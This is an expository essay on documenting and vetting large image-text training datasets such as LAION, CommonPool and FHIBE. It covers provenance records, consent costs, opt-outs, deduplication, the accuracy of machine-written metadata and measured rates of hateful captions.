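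A curator with a mission looks for sources that fit it, instead of starting with whatever a web crawl turns up. In Jo and Gebru's example, the curator asks where to find pictures of wedding ceremonies across cultures. They also apply this approach to WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI collected for its GPT-2 language model by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. They draft a mission for a companion dataset that would gather the English of Americans who seldom write online. To collect it, they suggest recording oral histories and sending staff to rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods.

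Some archives also let the people concerned help decide how their material is handled. Mukurtu, a system built for Indigenous communities, lets them upload their own material, mark what is sensitive and decide who may see it. Professional bodies provide some enforcement, since archivists who break the code of conduct can lose their membership.

Jo and Gebru concede that machine-learning datasets are larger than archival collections and that only further study can establish how well archival methods transfer. Archivists save much of their labour by describing a folder at a time, which works because the papers in a folder usually share an origin, so one note on provenance covers them all. This method is hard to apply to a shuffled link index because neighbouring rows generally have no common origin.

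### What came back from LAION-400M in 2021

Birhane and colleagues supplied the first detailed evidence of what an uncurated image-text dataset contains. In September 2021 they typed ordinary words into the search page that LAION had published with LAION-400M. Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina", and for family terms such as "aunty" and "mummy", returned pictures from pornographic websites. Some showed rape, and others were faked pictures of famous women. The researchers judged that the results for words such as "CEO", "terrorist" and "beautiful" reflected racial and sexual stereotypes.

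The search software might have over-represented such pictures, so they also examined the dataset's table directly. They selected every pair whose caption contained one of three words. Among those, they counted the pairs whose caption or image address contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". They then looked up how LAION's own software had labelled those pairs.

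| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with a listed term | Of these, labelled explicit by LAION | Labelled unlikely to be explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 4,013 |

Birhane and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that LAION's labels are unreliable, but the percentages are likely to be too high. "Hot" and "adult" occur in innocent captions, and a plain search for the letters would also find "hot" inside "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues write that proper filtering needs much more sophisticated methods.

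The counts do not contradict LAION's estimate that less than 1% of the dataset was explicit, either. The 25,201 pairs with a listed term make up 0.006% of the 414 million. But the counts suggest that explicit material clusters around words for particular groups of women, which an overall percentage does not show. A model trained on the data may learn that association even if such pictures are rare.

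The audit also tested the CLIP score, which LAION had used to discard image-text pairs scoring below 0.3. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, the caption "a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31, so the filter would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the insulting one. The researchers got a similar result with an official portrait of Barack Obama and a caption repeating a conspiracy theory about his birthplace. They wrote these captions to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurred in the dataset.

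The researchers argue from these findings that collecting data has become cheap while cleaning it up remains slow and costly. LAION could gather a billion pairs for $5,000, but checking each pair for ten seconds, at two cents a pair, would cost $20 million. The researchers also report nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their colleagues to avoid exposing them to the pictures. Automatic filters reduce the labour but always make some errors, and an error rate of 0.1% would leave a million errors in a billion items.

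Their remedy is milder than Bender and colleagues' rule. They judge that the potential harm of releasing LAION-400M under a permissive licence outweighs the benefit, and they would restrict it to non-commercial research. They oppose withdrawing it, because outsiders would lose a rare chance to study such data. They leave open whether anyone should release a dataset without being able to clean it, noting that a ban might reserve large datasets for the organisations rich enough to clean them.

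### What FHIBE's curators paid for 10,318 photographs

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is the best source for understanding what full vetting requires. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it at Sony AI, a Sony research division, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to test whether software that detects faces or describes pictures works equally well for everyone. The photographs have detailed annotations, such as age, ancestry and body position, instead of web captions.

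Companies hired by Sony AI recruited people to submit pictures of themselves. Everyone shown in a picture had to sign a consent form explaining how others would use the data, including biometric data, and whoever owned the rights had to sign a copyright agreement. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony AI then removes the picture, replaces it with a similar one if possible, and notifies registered users, who must delete their copies under the terms of use. The recruiting companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that.

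Sony AI collected 28,703 pictures, but most proved unusable. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's specifications, and another 5,855, a fifth of the total, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. Checkers later removed 3,848 more because they suspected that the submitter was not the person shown. Xiang and colleagues think the pay may have attracted fraud, particularly the higher rates for groups that were hard to recruit.

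The curators then searched online by hand for pictures of 400 randomly chosen participants from those who remained. They found pictures of 14 people, or 3.5%, and removed them. If the rate was similar among the roughly 1,600 people outside the sample, pictures of several dozen more may also be online. Some of those people may have posted and submitted their own photographs, so a match doesn't prove fraud. Still, the finding qualifies the claim in Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* that every participant gave informed, revocable consent, because the curators hold a form for each person but can't be certain who signed it.

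The pictures cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to around $74 per published picture. This total excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. At $10.75 a picture, with no other costs, a dataset the size of ImageNet would cost $150 million and one the size of CommonPool $138 billion.

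Pictures without people are cheaper to collect. Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photographs of everyday objects, which cost $1.08 per picture, not counting researchers' time. At that rate, 12.8 billion pictures would still cost almost $14 billion.

FHIBE works well for its purpose. Sony AI's researchers used it to show that CLIP chose a gender-neutral description with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". They also traced the lower accuracy of face-matching software for women to women's more varied hairstyles, a link that a less detailed dataset could not have revealed.

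FHIBE's terms forbid training models on it, except for tools that reduce bias. The ban keeps the test fair, since a model trained on the pictures would score too well, and it keeps participants' faces out of image generators. Because of the ban, FHIBE provides no evidence on how well a model trained on fully vetted pictures would perform. Xiang, the lead author, has acknowledged that FHIBE does not solve the problem of training data, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*.

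### Licensed pictures and the people in them

A cheaper approach is to collect pictures that their owners have already released. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million images that are labelled as public domain or carry a CC0 licence, by which an owner gives up copyright. According to the paper, it was the largest public-domain image-text dataset at the time. It is about the size of CC12M, an early collection of captioned web images.

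*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) introduces CommonCatalog, a similar dataset drawn from Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let owners permit reuse on stated conditions. Sorting the pictures took some care, because many licences did not expressly allow adapted versions and some ruled out commercial use. Few of the pictures had usable captions, so both datasets rely on captions written by software.

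These licences resolve most of the copyright problem but not the question of consent, because the photographer usually grants the licence. If the wedding photographer releases the picture under CC0, the guest still hasn't agreed to anything. This hardly matters for a nineteenth-century portrait, but Flickr has many recent photographs of living people.

Researchers disagree about how far a permissive licence justifies collecting an image. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) discusses FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, and argues that ethical and legal objections to it are "significantly less substantial" because the photographers chose permissive licences. Xiang and colleagues call it a mistake to assume that Creative Commons licences deal with privacy. Xiang and colleagues have the better argument when a picture shows someone other than the photographer, because the photographer has no authority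 to waive another person's privacy.

Small projects can record both image licences and the consent of the people pictured. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), a dataset for judging image compression, needed only 70 source pictures. The team kept the original URL of each downloaded picture to preserve information about its licence and source. Researchers and collaborators contributed another 1,180 candidates under CC0, and the team reports that the individuals photographed gave consent.

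### Model quality, bias and money

An obvious objection is that small datasets cannot train general-purpose models, since developers have gained so much from scale. Bender and colleagues reply that the pursuit of size has drawn effort away from methods that would work with carefully curated data. They also doubt that larger language models are making progress towards understanding, but this argument has become less convincing as models trained on web-scale data have improved. *Public Domain 12M* argues more practically that 12.4 million image-text pairs are enough to train a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

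A model trained only on data that can be documented would probably be weaker than the best models. In Google's ALIGN experiments, the same model matched captions to pictures far better when trained on 1.8 billion noisy pairs than on 12 million. Cleaner captions would narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that they would close it. Supporters of limiting collection to what can be documented therefore have to argue that some loss of ability is acceptable, and they have not shown how large that loss would be for general-purpose models.

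Small collections can be biased too, as Jo and Gebru admit. Traditional archives concentrated on governments and social elites until the 1960s, and a selective policy gives whoever writes it power over what survives. Jo and Gebru argue that several people working under written rules at least share that power, while a single engineer who compiles a dataset is accountable to no one.

Bender and colleagues add that size does not guarantee variety. They cite surveys in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Filtering can reduce variety further. One large text dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which probably removed many pages written by and for gay people.

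Curators who select images can correct a known gap. Africa supplies 44.7% of FHIBE's pictures but only about 3% of those in COCO, a standard set of web photographs. FHIBE is also imbalanced, with just 4.4% of its pictures from Europe. It is less visually varied than datasets taken from the web, because people tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame. On the Vendi score, a measure of variety, FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three web-scraped datasets and 29 and 42 for two earlier consent-based sets. Selection works best for differences that the curators have thought of, and a large crawl may include others, as Google's researchers found with rarely used languages.

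Cost is the hardest objection to answer. If each picture costs $10, only rich companies can afford to obtain consent, and FHIBE's sponsor is a multinational. Jo and Gebru propose that institutions share the expense as libraries do. More than 170 library consortia existed by 2003, buying journal subscriptions together and avoiding duplicate collections. But members complained of bureaucracy and said the richer ones dominated. Technology companies also have commercial reasons not to share their data.

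FHIBE's approach is also expensive. At its price per picture, $1 million from each of a hundred institutions would buy about 9 million pictures, fewer than ImageNet holds, and leave nothing for checking them. According to an interview with Xiang in AI Magazine (2026), many organisations continue scraping because it is "inexpensive and familiar". Scraping is inexpensive partly because curators don't pay the people in the pictures and outsiders do much of the work of finding problems.

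### Small datasets that nobody documented in time

Limiting a dataset's size makes documentation feasible, but curators still have to do it. ImageNet's curators first released the dataset in 2009. It took them until December 2019 to recommend removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, many of which were offensive or described things that a picture cannot show. A project to blur faces followed in 2021.

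By then ImageNet was widely used, and many users ignored the corrections. Birhane and colleagues report that Google trained new models on the unfiltered version and that the organisers of a 2021 contest explicitly allowed entrants to do the same. Twenty people could have looked at every image for ten seconds within a year, so the dataset's size alone does not explain the delay.

Tiny Images, a dataset of about 80 million thumbnails, had a similar history. Researchers at MIT assembled it in 2006 by searching the web for nouns from a dictionary database, and withdrew it in 2020 after Birhane and Prabhu reported racial slurs among the labels. The MIT researchers explained that the images were too numerous and too small for people to find every offensive one by hand. In 2006 they could have removed the slurs from the list of nouns before searching. Withdrawal came too late to stop the dataset's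 use. A study cited by Birhane and colleagues found that copies of Tiny Images and two other withdrawn datasets remained easy to get, and that researchers had used them in hundreds of papers.

Even datasets made by medical specialists have large gaps in their documentation. Muthu and Shalen scored LIDC-IDRI and three other well-known medical imaging datasets, the smallest of which has about a thousand scans, against 22 requirements. The four averaged 29% overall and 8% on provenance. Provenance here means who annotated a scan, their qualifications, the tool they used, the date, and who checked the result. It does not cover where the scan came from or whether the patient agreed. Muthu and Shalen also wrote the standard they were testing against, and they gave only partial credit for facts that appeared in a published paper but not in the dataset's files, so the low score partly reflects a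 format that did not exist when the datasets were released. But two of the four, including CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays, scored zero on provenance.

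## The case for documentation that grows with the dataset

Curators often neglect the records of even small datasets, so some researchers want the software that collects a dataset to document it too. The software would create a record for each item automatically, even in a dataset of ten billion items. No single paper states this position as a rule, the way Bender and colleagues did for theirs. Its parts come from studies of text datasets, from metadata formats and from the makers of open models.

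Some of the information, such as the page address and the date of the crawl, is available during collection. Saving it automatically brings *d*, the cost of documenting one item under Bender and colleagues' rule, close to zero. If each record took 500 bytes, the records for all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool would fill 6.4 terabytes. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran counts over more than 35 terabytes of text on one large server. Storage and computing are therefore affordable, and the doubts about this approach concern what a machine can find out.

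### Records for the dataset, the source and the item

Documentation can describe a whole dataset, one source within it, or one item. A source is the common origin of many items, such as a website, an archive or an earlier dataset that the curator reused. The table shows what each level can contribute to vetting.

| Level | Provenance | Consent | Privacy | Potential for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
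| Whole dataset | Method and period of collection | Whether the curators asked anyone | Estimated number of faces or email addresses | Known risks and uses to avoid |
| Source | Website, archive or earlier dataset | Terms of use, general licence, opt-out | Kind of people likely to appear | Kind of material the source publishes |
| Item | Page, date and file | Licence for this picture, later withdrawal | Faces and names in this pair | Filter scores, complaints, removal |

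Datasheets, and the summaries of training data that European law now requires, stay above the level of the item.

Documenting sources saves the most labour. If a museum releases 200,000 photographs under one agreement, a single entry covers them all. A photo-sharing site is harder to document because each user may have chosen a different licence.

A curator needs a record for each item to act on a single picture. If a guest in a wedding photograph complains, the curator can use the record to find the photograph's row, remove it and tell people who downloaded the dataset. But no level of documentation supplies the guest's consent. Software can copy only what is on a web page, and that rarely includes whether the people in a photograph agreed to its publication.

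### What Dodge and colleagues found in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first attempts to document a web-scale dataset. It examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a text dataset of 365 million documents that Google researchers had made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The Google researchers had published code for recreating C4, but running it cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues began by putting a copy online.

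"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" first examined the web addresses of the pages in C4. Patents.google.com contributed the most text, ahead of Wikipedia and the news sites, and 58,394 pages came from the US military's domain. The paper estimated when a million of the pages were written by using the date the Internet Archive first saved each one, and about 92% dated from 2011 to 2019. It estimated location from where pages were hosted. Of the 175,000 pages it checked, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

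Both estimates rely on indirect evidence. The Internet Archive had only about 65% of C4's pages and sometimes saved them months after publication. A Nigerian website may also run on an American server. Even so, a reader learns more from these estimates than from the description "a crawl of the web".

Dodge and colleagues then examined the text and found machine-translated documents and test questions used to evaluate language models. Finally, they studied the documents that C4's makers had excluded under the rule against about 400 mostly sexual words, which Bender and colleagues criticised. Without that rule, C4 would have had about 30 million more documents. They used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science or law. According to software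 that estimates dialect, the rule removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans.

This effect could be found only by comparing the finished dataset with a second version made without the rule. Curators of image-text datasets can make the same kind of comparison possible by logging what each filter discards. Users of CommonPool can make it for CLIP filtering, because the curators left that step to them.

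Dodge and colleagues studied the dataset as a whole and its main sources. They left personal information and copyrighted text to later work, and opened a public page where others could report problems.

### Counting and searching LAION's captions

Elazar and colleagues built general counting and search tools for this kind of study and applied them to ten datasets, including LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

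For simple counts, such as the number of items from each website, the software divides the dataset among many processors and adds up their results. It finds duplicates by converting each text into a hash and counting how often each hash occurs, which avoids holding every text in memory to compare them. Two different texts can have the same hash by chance, but a second run with different settings gave the same counts. For searches, the software uses an index that lists the documents containing each word.

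In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.3 billion captions were exact copies of another caption. The most common, "Front Cover", occurred a million times. Images with the same caption may still differ, since a million different books can each have a front cover, but Elazar and colleagues could not compare the pictures because their tools covered only text. They also found that about 6% of the pairs, or roughly 140 million, came from cdn.shopify.com, a server that stores pictures for online shops. LAION's table has no page addresses to show which shops published them.

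Researchers searched for personal information using patterns that match anything written like an email address or a phone number, then checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand. In LAION-2B-en, 94 of the email matches were genuine but only 7 of the phone number matches were, perhaps because captions contain many product codes. In a collection of scientific papers, every phone number match they checked was genuine. A filter's error rate therefore has to be measured again for each dataset. These checks measured only false alarms, not how many real addresses and numbers the patterns missed.

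### Nearly 4,000 datasets traced by hand

Software can copy a licence from a dataset's web page, but that licence may conflict with the terms under which the material was first published. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured how often this happens. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's audit of 3,916 datasets, which did not cover image datasets.

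Specialists traced each dataset back through code repositories, websites and papers to its original source. They recorded the dataset's licence separately from the terms set by its sources.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction from a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence and source terms are inconsistent | 79% | 55% | 65% |

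The first row counts datasets, and the other two measure the amount of text or the hours of recording. Much of the conflict in speech and video comes from YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even if the uploader chose a permissive licence. For text, the restriction often came from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid using their models' output to build competing models. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms have legal force.

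"Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video" describes the search for terms and licences as onerous. The search takes less work than the number of datasets suggests, because the 3,916 datasets drew on 798 sources and a finding about one source applies to every dataset that uses it. A crawl such as CommonPool takes images from too many websites for anyone to read all their terms, so its curators would have to rely on machine-readable signals, such as robots.txt or a link to a Creative Commons licence.

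### Croissant, a format for software to read

Datasheets are written in ordinary prose, so they are hard to search or compare by machine. Croissant is a standard file format for documenting datasets, built on the vocabulary that search engines use to recognise datasets on the web. *Croissant* (2024) divides the description into four layers. The first gives the name, licence and creators, and the second lists the files. The third describes how the files combine into records, for example by joining an image file to a row of a table. The fourth specifies how training software should use the data, such as which items to reserve for testing.

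In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added fields to the Croissant format for recording how a dataset was collected and processed, who labelled it, what sensitive information it contains and its known limits. They designed the fields for five uses, including safety assessment and legal compliance checks. They note that people usually gather safety information item by item and then add it up for the whole dataset. The totals are easier to read, but nobody can trace them back to a particular picture. A Croissant file can describe a column of page addresses if the dataset has one, but it cannot restore addresses that the curators discarded.

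According to MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that maintains the Croissant metadata format, 700,000 datasets now use it. Version 1.1, published early in 2026, adds provenance and usage rules that software can read. The Open Data Institute lists Common Crawl among the new adopters, which could help because most open image-text datasets start from it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant's responsible-AI fields compulsory for datasets submitted in 2026.

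Compulsory fields do not guarantee good answers. A curator can truthfully write "not collected" in the consent field, as MONET's curators did in their datasheet.

### A record for the wedding photograph

An item record would contain the information the software has when it collects a picture, along with any later changes. The table compares invented entries for the wedding photograph with what the curators of LAION-5B and CommonPool released.

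| Field | Example entry | In LAION-5B | In CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page address | The gallery page of the photographer's firm | No | No |
| Image address | The file on a storage company's server | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Crawled in May 2021, downloaded in January 2023 | No | No |
| Content hash | Fingerprint of the downloaded file | No | Yes |
| Declared licence | None found on the page | At most a Creative Commons link | No |
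| Opt-out status | robots.txt permitted crawling in May 2021 | No | No |
| Filter scores | CLIP score 0.31, one face detected | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates of the filters | Face detector misses 5% of faces in a checked sample | No | No |
| Removal history | Withdrawn in March 2024 at a guest's request | No | No |

Both datasets kept the information developers need to download and select images, but left out most of what an outsider needs to find an image's owner or confirm permission to use it.

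The dates matter because a website that permitted crawlers in 2021 may have excluded them since, and a later user needs to know when somebody last checked its terms. Error rates describe a filter rather than an individual picture, so the record could name the filter's version and point to one shared set of test results.

The entry recording a photograph's removal has to remain after the curator deletes the link. Otherwise, someone who merges an old copy of the dataset into a new one may put the photograph back. For illegal images, a public entry would be dangerous because anyone with an old copy could use it to find them.

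More complete records also reduce privacy. The page address may reveal the couple's names and the date and place of the wedding, which makes it easier to identify the guest. A curator could keep such fields in a separate table and give access only to people who handle complaints or audit the dataset. This would protect the guest but make the public dataset harder for other outsiders to check.

### When the picture behind a link changes

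Suppose the photographer's firm closes and lets its web domain lapse. Whoever registers the domain next can put anything at the old addresses, including advertisements, pornography or pictures designed to corrupt a model. The CLIP score and safety labels in the index would still describe the wedding photograph.

A content hash lets a user detect when a downloaded file differs from the one the curator filtered. The curator's software computes the hash from the bytes of the file it downloads, and the user's software repeats the calculation on its own download. If the hashes differ, the curator's scores and labels may no longer apply. Users of CommonPool can make this check, but LAION-5B's original table included no hashes.

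The check is good at catching deliberate changes but also rejects many harmless ones. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if the website saves the same photograph at a slightly lower quality, while a perceptual hash tolerates such changes. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used a perceptual hash for three-dimensional medical scans. The software shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the median and 0 for the others. Similar scans produce similar strings of 4,096 digits, and the software counts the positions where two strings differ.

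A record could hold both kinds of hash. A matching cryptographic hash would confirm that the file is unchanged. If it didn't match, the perceptual hash would show whether the user probably has a re-saved copy or a different picture. Perceptual hashes also help find other copies of a picture someone wants removed, and investigators use similar fingerprints to look for known illegal images.

### Apertus 1.5 and the missing page address

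Apertus 1.5 is a good current example of documentation by source. ETH Zurich, EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre developed this pair of open models, which accept text, images and sound. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model's image data came to 821.6 million samples.

For each source, the team examined the origin, version and declared licence, the older datasets inside it, and the provenance of individual samples where available. A public inventory lists the exact version of each source, the script that downloads it and the filters applied to it. When a medical or satellite collection combined several datasets, the team approved parts of it separately instead of trusting the overall licence. The team excluded material limited to research or non-commercial use.

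The team also applied opt-outs retroactively, so if a website now excludes crawlers in its robots.txt file, its older pages are removed from the training data too. This works only if each record includes the page address. MINT-1T, a large open dataset of documents with images, includes addresses for its web pages. A strict rule, keeping only images from websites whose robots.txt files were in an existing database, would have discarded about 96% of MINT-1T. The team instead excluded only websites known to have opted out, which removed about 2%. This difference suggests that for most of the images, "no opt-out found" meant that the website's robots.txt file was missing from the database.

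The team noted that it could not apply website opt-outs to some other datasets, which gave only the address of an image server or the name of an older dataset. It rightly declined to treat the hosting company as the owner, since a storage company's robots.txt doesn't reflect a photographer's wishes. But nothing in its account suggests that it left these pictures out of training. LAION-5B and CommonPool have the same gap because their curators dropped the page address, which removed a simple way to honour refusals that website owners would make years later.

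*OBELICS* (2023) describes a dataset of 141 million web pages in which 353 million images remain in their original places among the paragraphs, so it was possible by then to keep images with the pages they came from, even in a large dataset. The dataset also excludes images whose creators had registered an objection to AI training with a company called Spawning, though this covers only creators who know about the register.

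Xu and colleagues reviewed their sources but mostly relied on the original publishers' filters for image content, and did not scan the images comprehensively for sexual or violent material.

### How merging datasets hides where images came from

Even good documentation is lost if the next curator doesn't copy it. Kirchhoff and colleagues studied this problem in medical imaging, where developers now build large training sets by merging small public ones. The researchers gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and looked for duplicates.

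The analysis found 118,487 pairs of duplicates, involving 64,888 scans. Removing the extra copies reduced the collection by 7.2%. Part of the analysis counted 782 datasets from one platform as a single dataset, which left 253 datasets, 136 of which overlapped with at least one other.

LiTS, a dataset of liver scans, shows how the copies spread. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG both include LiTS, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those collections. A researcher who trains a model on AbdomenAtlas and tests it on LiTS may therefore be testing it on scans it was trained on. The copies would also make it harder to withdraw a scan. If a hospital asked the makers of LiTS to delete one, the curators of AbdomenAtlas might hold two copies under other names and never learn that the request concerned them.

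Hashing identified 56,051 of these connections, fewer than half. The other 62,436 required methods adapted to particular datasets or manual tracing. The researchers checked the hashing by hand on 5,000 pairs, each made up of a scan and its closest match. Of the 1,000 pairs the software had flagged, 989 were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. The true amount of duplication is therefore higher than they report. A match also doesn't show which of the two datasets had the scan first.

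Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that curators publish a short machine-readable file with each merged collection, listing the source datasets, how much of each they used, what they changed and how they handled duplicates. This would preserve provenance for each source dataset. The duplication rate comes from scans in medical repositories and may not apply to web pictures, but image-text datasets are merged in the same way. MONET, for example, draws on LAION, and its curators could not copy page addresses that LAION had never published.

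### How accurate machine-written records are

Software makes few mistakes when it copies an address or computes a hash, but it makes more when it has to interpret something, and the most valuable metadata fields often require interpretation. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates metadata from a dataset's files but relies on the user to provide any responsible-AI fields.

In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could fill in those fields too. They gave 24 systems papers that introduce datasets, asked for all 30 fields of a Croissant record, and compared the answers with human-checked records for 88 papers reserved for the test. A system got credit for correct and partly correct answers, and lost credit if it filled in a field that the paper had no information about.

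The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. It scored 0.752 on basic fields such as the licence and creator, and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields. Dividing the work among several steps or specialised prompts lowered its score to between 0.566 and 0.652. These approaches left at least 10.9% of the responsible-AI fields that the papers did document blank, compared with 2.4% for the single pass.

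The score is hard to translate into an error rate, but human checks give a rough estimate. To prepare the reference records, an earlier model filled in every field and 22 people rated its answers. They judged 83.4% fully correct. Most of the faulty answers were incomplete or had correct information in the wrong field, while 9.7% of the faulty answers were invented. That is about 1.6% of all ratings, or roughly one invented entry for every two datasets with 30 fields each. The true rate may be higher, because people who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it.

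Newer models may well do better, but they can't extract information that a paper omits. In the human-checked records, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields were empty because the paper didn't include the information. More material doesn't always help either, since *Less Is More?* (2026) found that extra context about a dataset could make language models' descriptions of it worse.

These experiments tested records for whole datasets, which a curator can still read and correct, but nobody can proofread item records for all 12.8 billion of CommonPool's pairs. If one field were wrong for 1% of the pairs, 128 million records would contain an error. Some detectors have much higher error rates, as the phone numbers in LAION's captions show, and Lee and colleagues also found automatic watermark detection unreliable. A wrong label can also do more damage than a missing one, since a developer who sees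 "no faces detected" has no reason to check for faces.

Sampling is a partial answer, because the work required does not grow with the dataset. A random sample of 1,000 items is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs to within about three percentage points, whether the dataset has a million items or a hundred billion. At ten seconds an item, one person could check the sample in under three hours. This is probably the best argument for automatic records, as long as curators publish the measured error rates with them.

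Sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. *OBELICS* reports a manual inspection of 250 documents that found no sexual images. With a sample that small, the true share could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 1.7 million documents. To be reasonably sure of finding something that occurs once in a million items, a curator would have to check about three million, which would take more than four working years.

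If software fills in the form after the data is collected, curators also have no chance to change their plans, which is why Gebru and colleagues wanted the answers written by hand. Curators can reasonably automate the counting and copying, but they would still have to answer the questions about purpose and consent themselves before they start collecting data.

### A record of origin is not permission

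A complete and correct record for the wedding photograph would show that the picture came from the photographer's website in May 2021, that robots.txt permitted crawling and that the page stated no licence. But the photographer never agreed to its use in training, and the guest may not know that the picture is online. Longpre and colleagues could likewise trace most of the video in their audit to its source, where they found restrictions on almost all of it.

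The record would make it easier to act on a refusal. The guest could search for the firm's website in the dataset, and the curator could remove the picture, find its copies and notify other users. Asking permission in advance would still be impractical at this scale. Even if the page address cut the time needed to find an owner and send one message from ten minutes to two, contacting the owners of every picture in CommonPool would take more than 210,000 working years.

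## Whether larger datasets hold more harmful content, and what filtering changes

A larger dataset will almost always contain more harmful content for curators to find. If three captions in every thousand are hateful, a dataset of a million image-text pairs has about 3,000 hateful captions and a dataset of a billion has about three million. Researchers disagree about whether the share also rises with size, for example from three hateful captions per thousand to four.

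The number of harmful items determines how much work vetting takes and how many data subjects are exposed. How often a model sees such material in training depends on its share of the dataset, because developers usually set the number of training examples in advance. If 0.3% of captions are hateful, a training run of 34 billion examples includes about 100 million hateful captions, counting repeats, whether the dataset holds 400 million pairs or two billion.

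### Counting hateful captions in two LAION datasets

The main evidence that the share of harmful content rises with dataset size comes from *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), which compares LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. LAION distributed the two datasets as 160 files, and the researchers drew 100,000 captions from each.

They scored the captions with pysentimiento, open-source software trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be hateful, to target particular people, and to be aggressive. A caption failed if any of its scores was above a threshold *t*, which the researchers usually set at 0.5. They call the percentage that failed the hate content rate:

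hate content rate = 100 × (sampled captions whose highest score exceeds *t*) / (all sampled captions)

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | 414 million | 2.32 billion |
| Files | 32 | 128 |
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate content rate at *t* = 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Failing captions implied for the whole dataset | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |

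LAION-2B-en had the higher rate at every threshold, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.5. The researchers also compared the rates of individual files, and the gap between the two averages was far larger than variation among files could produce, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Most of the increase in the number of failing captions comes from size alone. At LAION-400M's rate, a dataset of 2.32 billion pairs would have 6.9 million failing captions. The larger dataset's higher rate adds about 1.1 million.

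### The 12% headline and a failed forecast

Birhane and colleagues summarise their result as an increase of nearly 12% in hateful content. They get this figure from the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals, the bottom of LAION-2B-en's and the top of LAION-400M's:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%

This states the difference cautiously, since comparing the two rates directly gives a rise of about 15%. Both figures are relative to a small starting rate, and a reader could easily mistake them for percentage points. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or roughly one extra failing caption in every 2,200.

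The researchers also asked what someone who had audited only LAION-400M would have predicted for the larger dataset. Using the top of the smaller dataset's interval, that person would have expected at most 7.1 million failing captions. The sample from LAION-2B-en implies at least 7.9 million. (The paper gives 8.6 million as the upper end of this estimate, but 0.347% of 2.32 billion is 8.05 million.)

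Birhane and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of Common Crawl. Web pages link to one another in clusters, so items taken from them are not independent, although the usual formula for a confidence interval assumes they are. A simpler reason is that a confidence interval covers the error from sampling one dataset, and LAION-2B-en was a different dataset, collected under different rules.

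### Hateful captions beside inoffensive pictures

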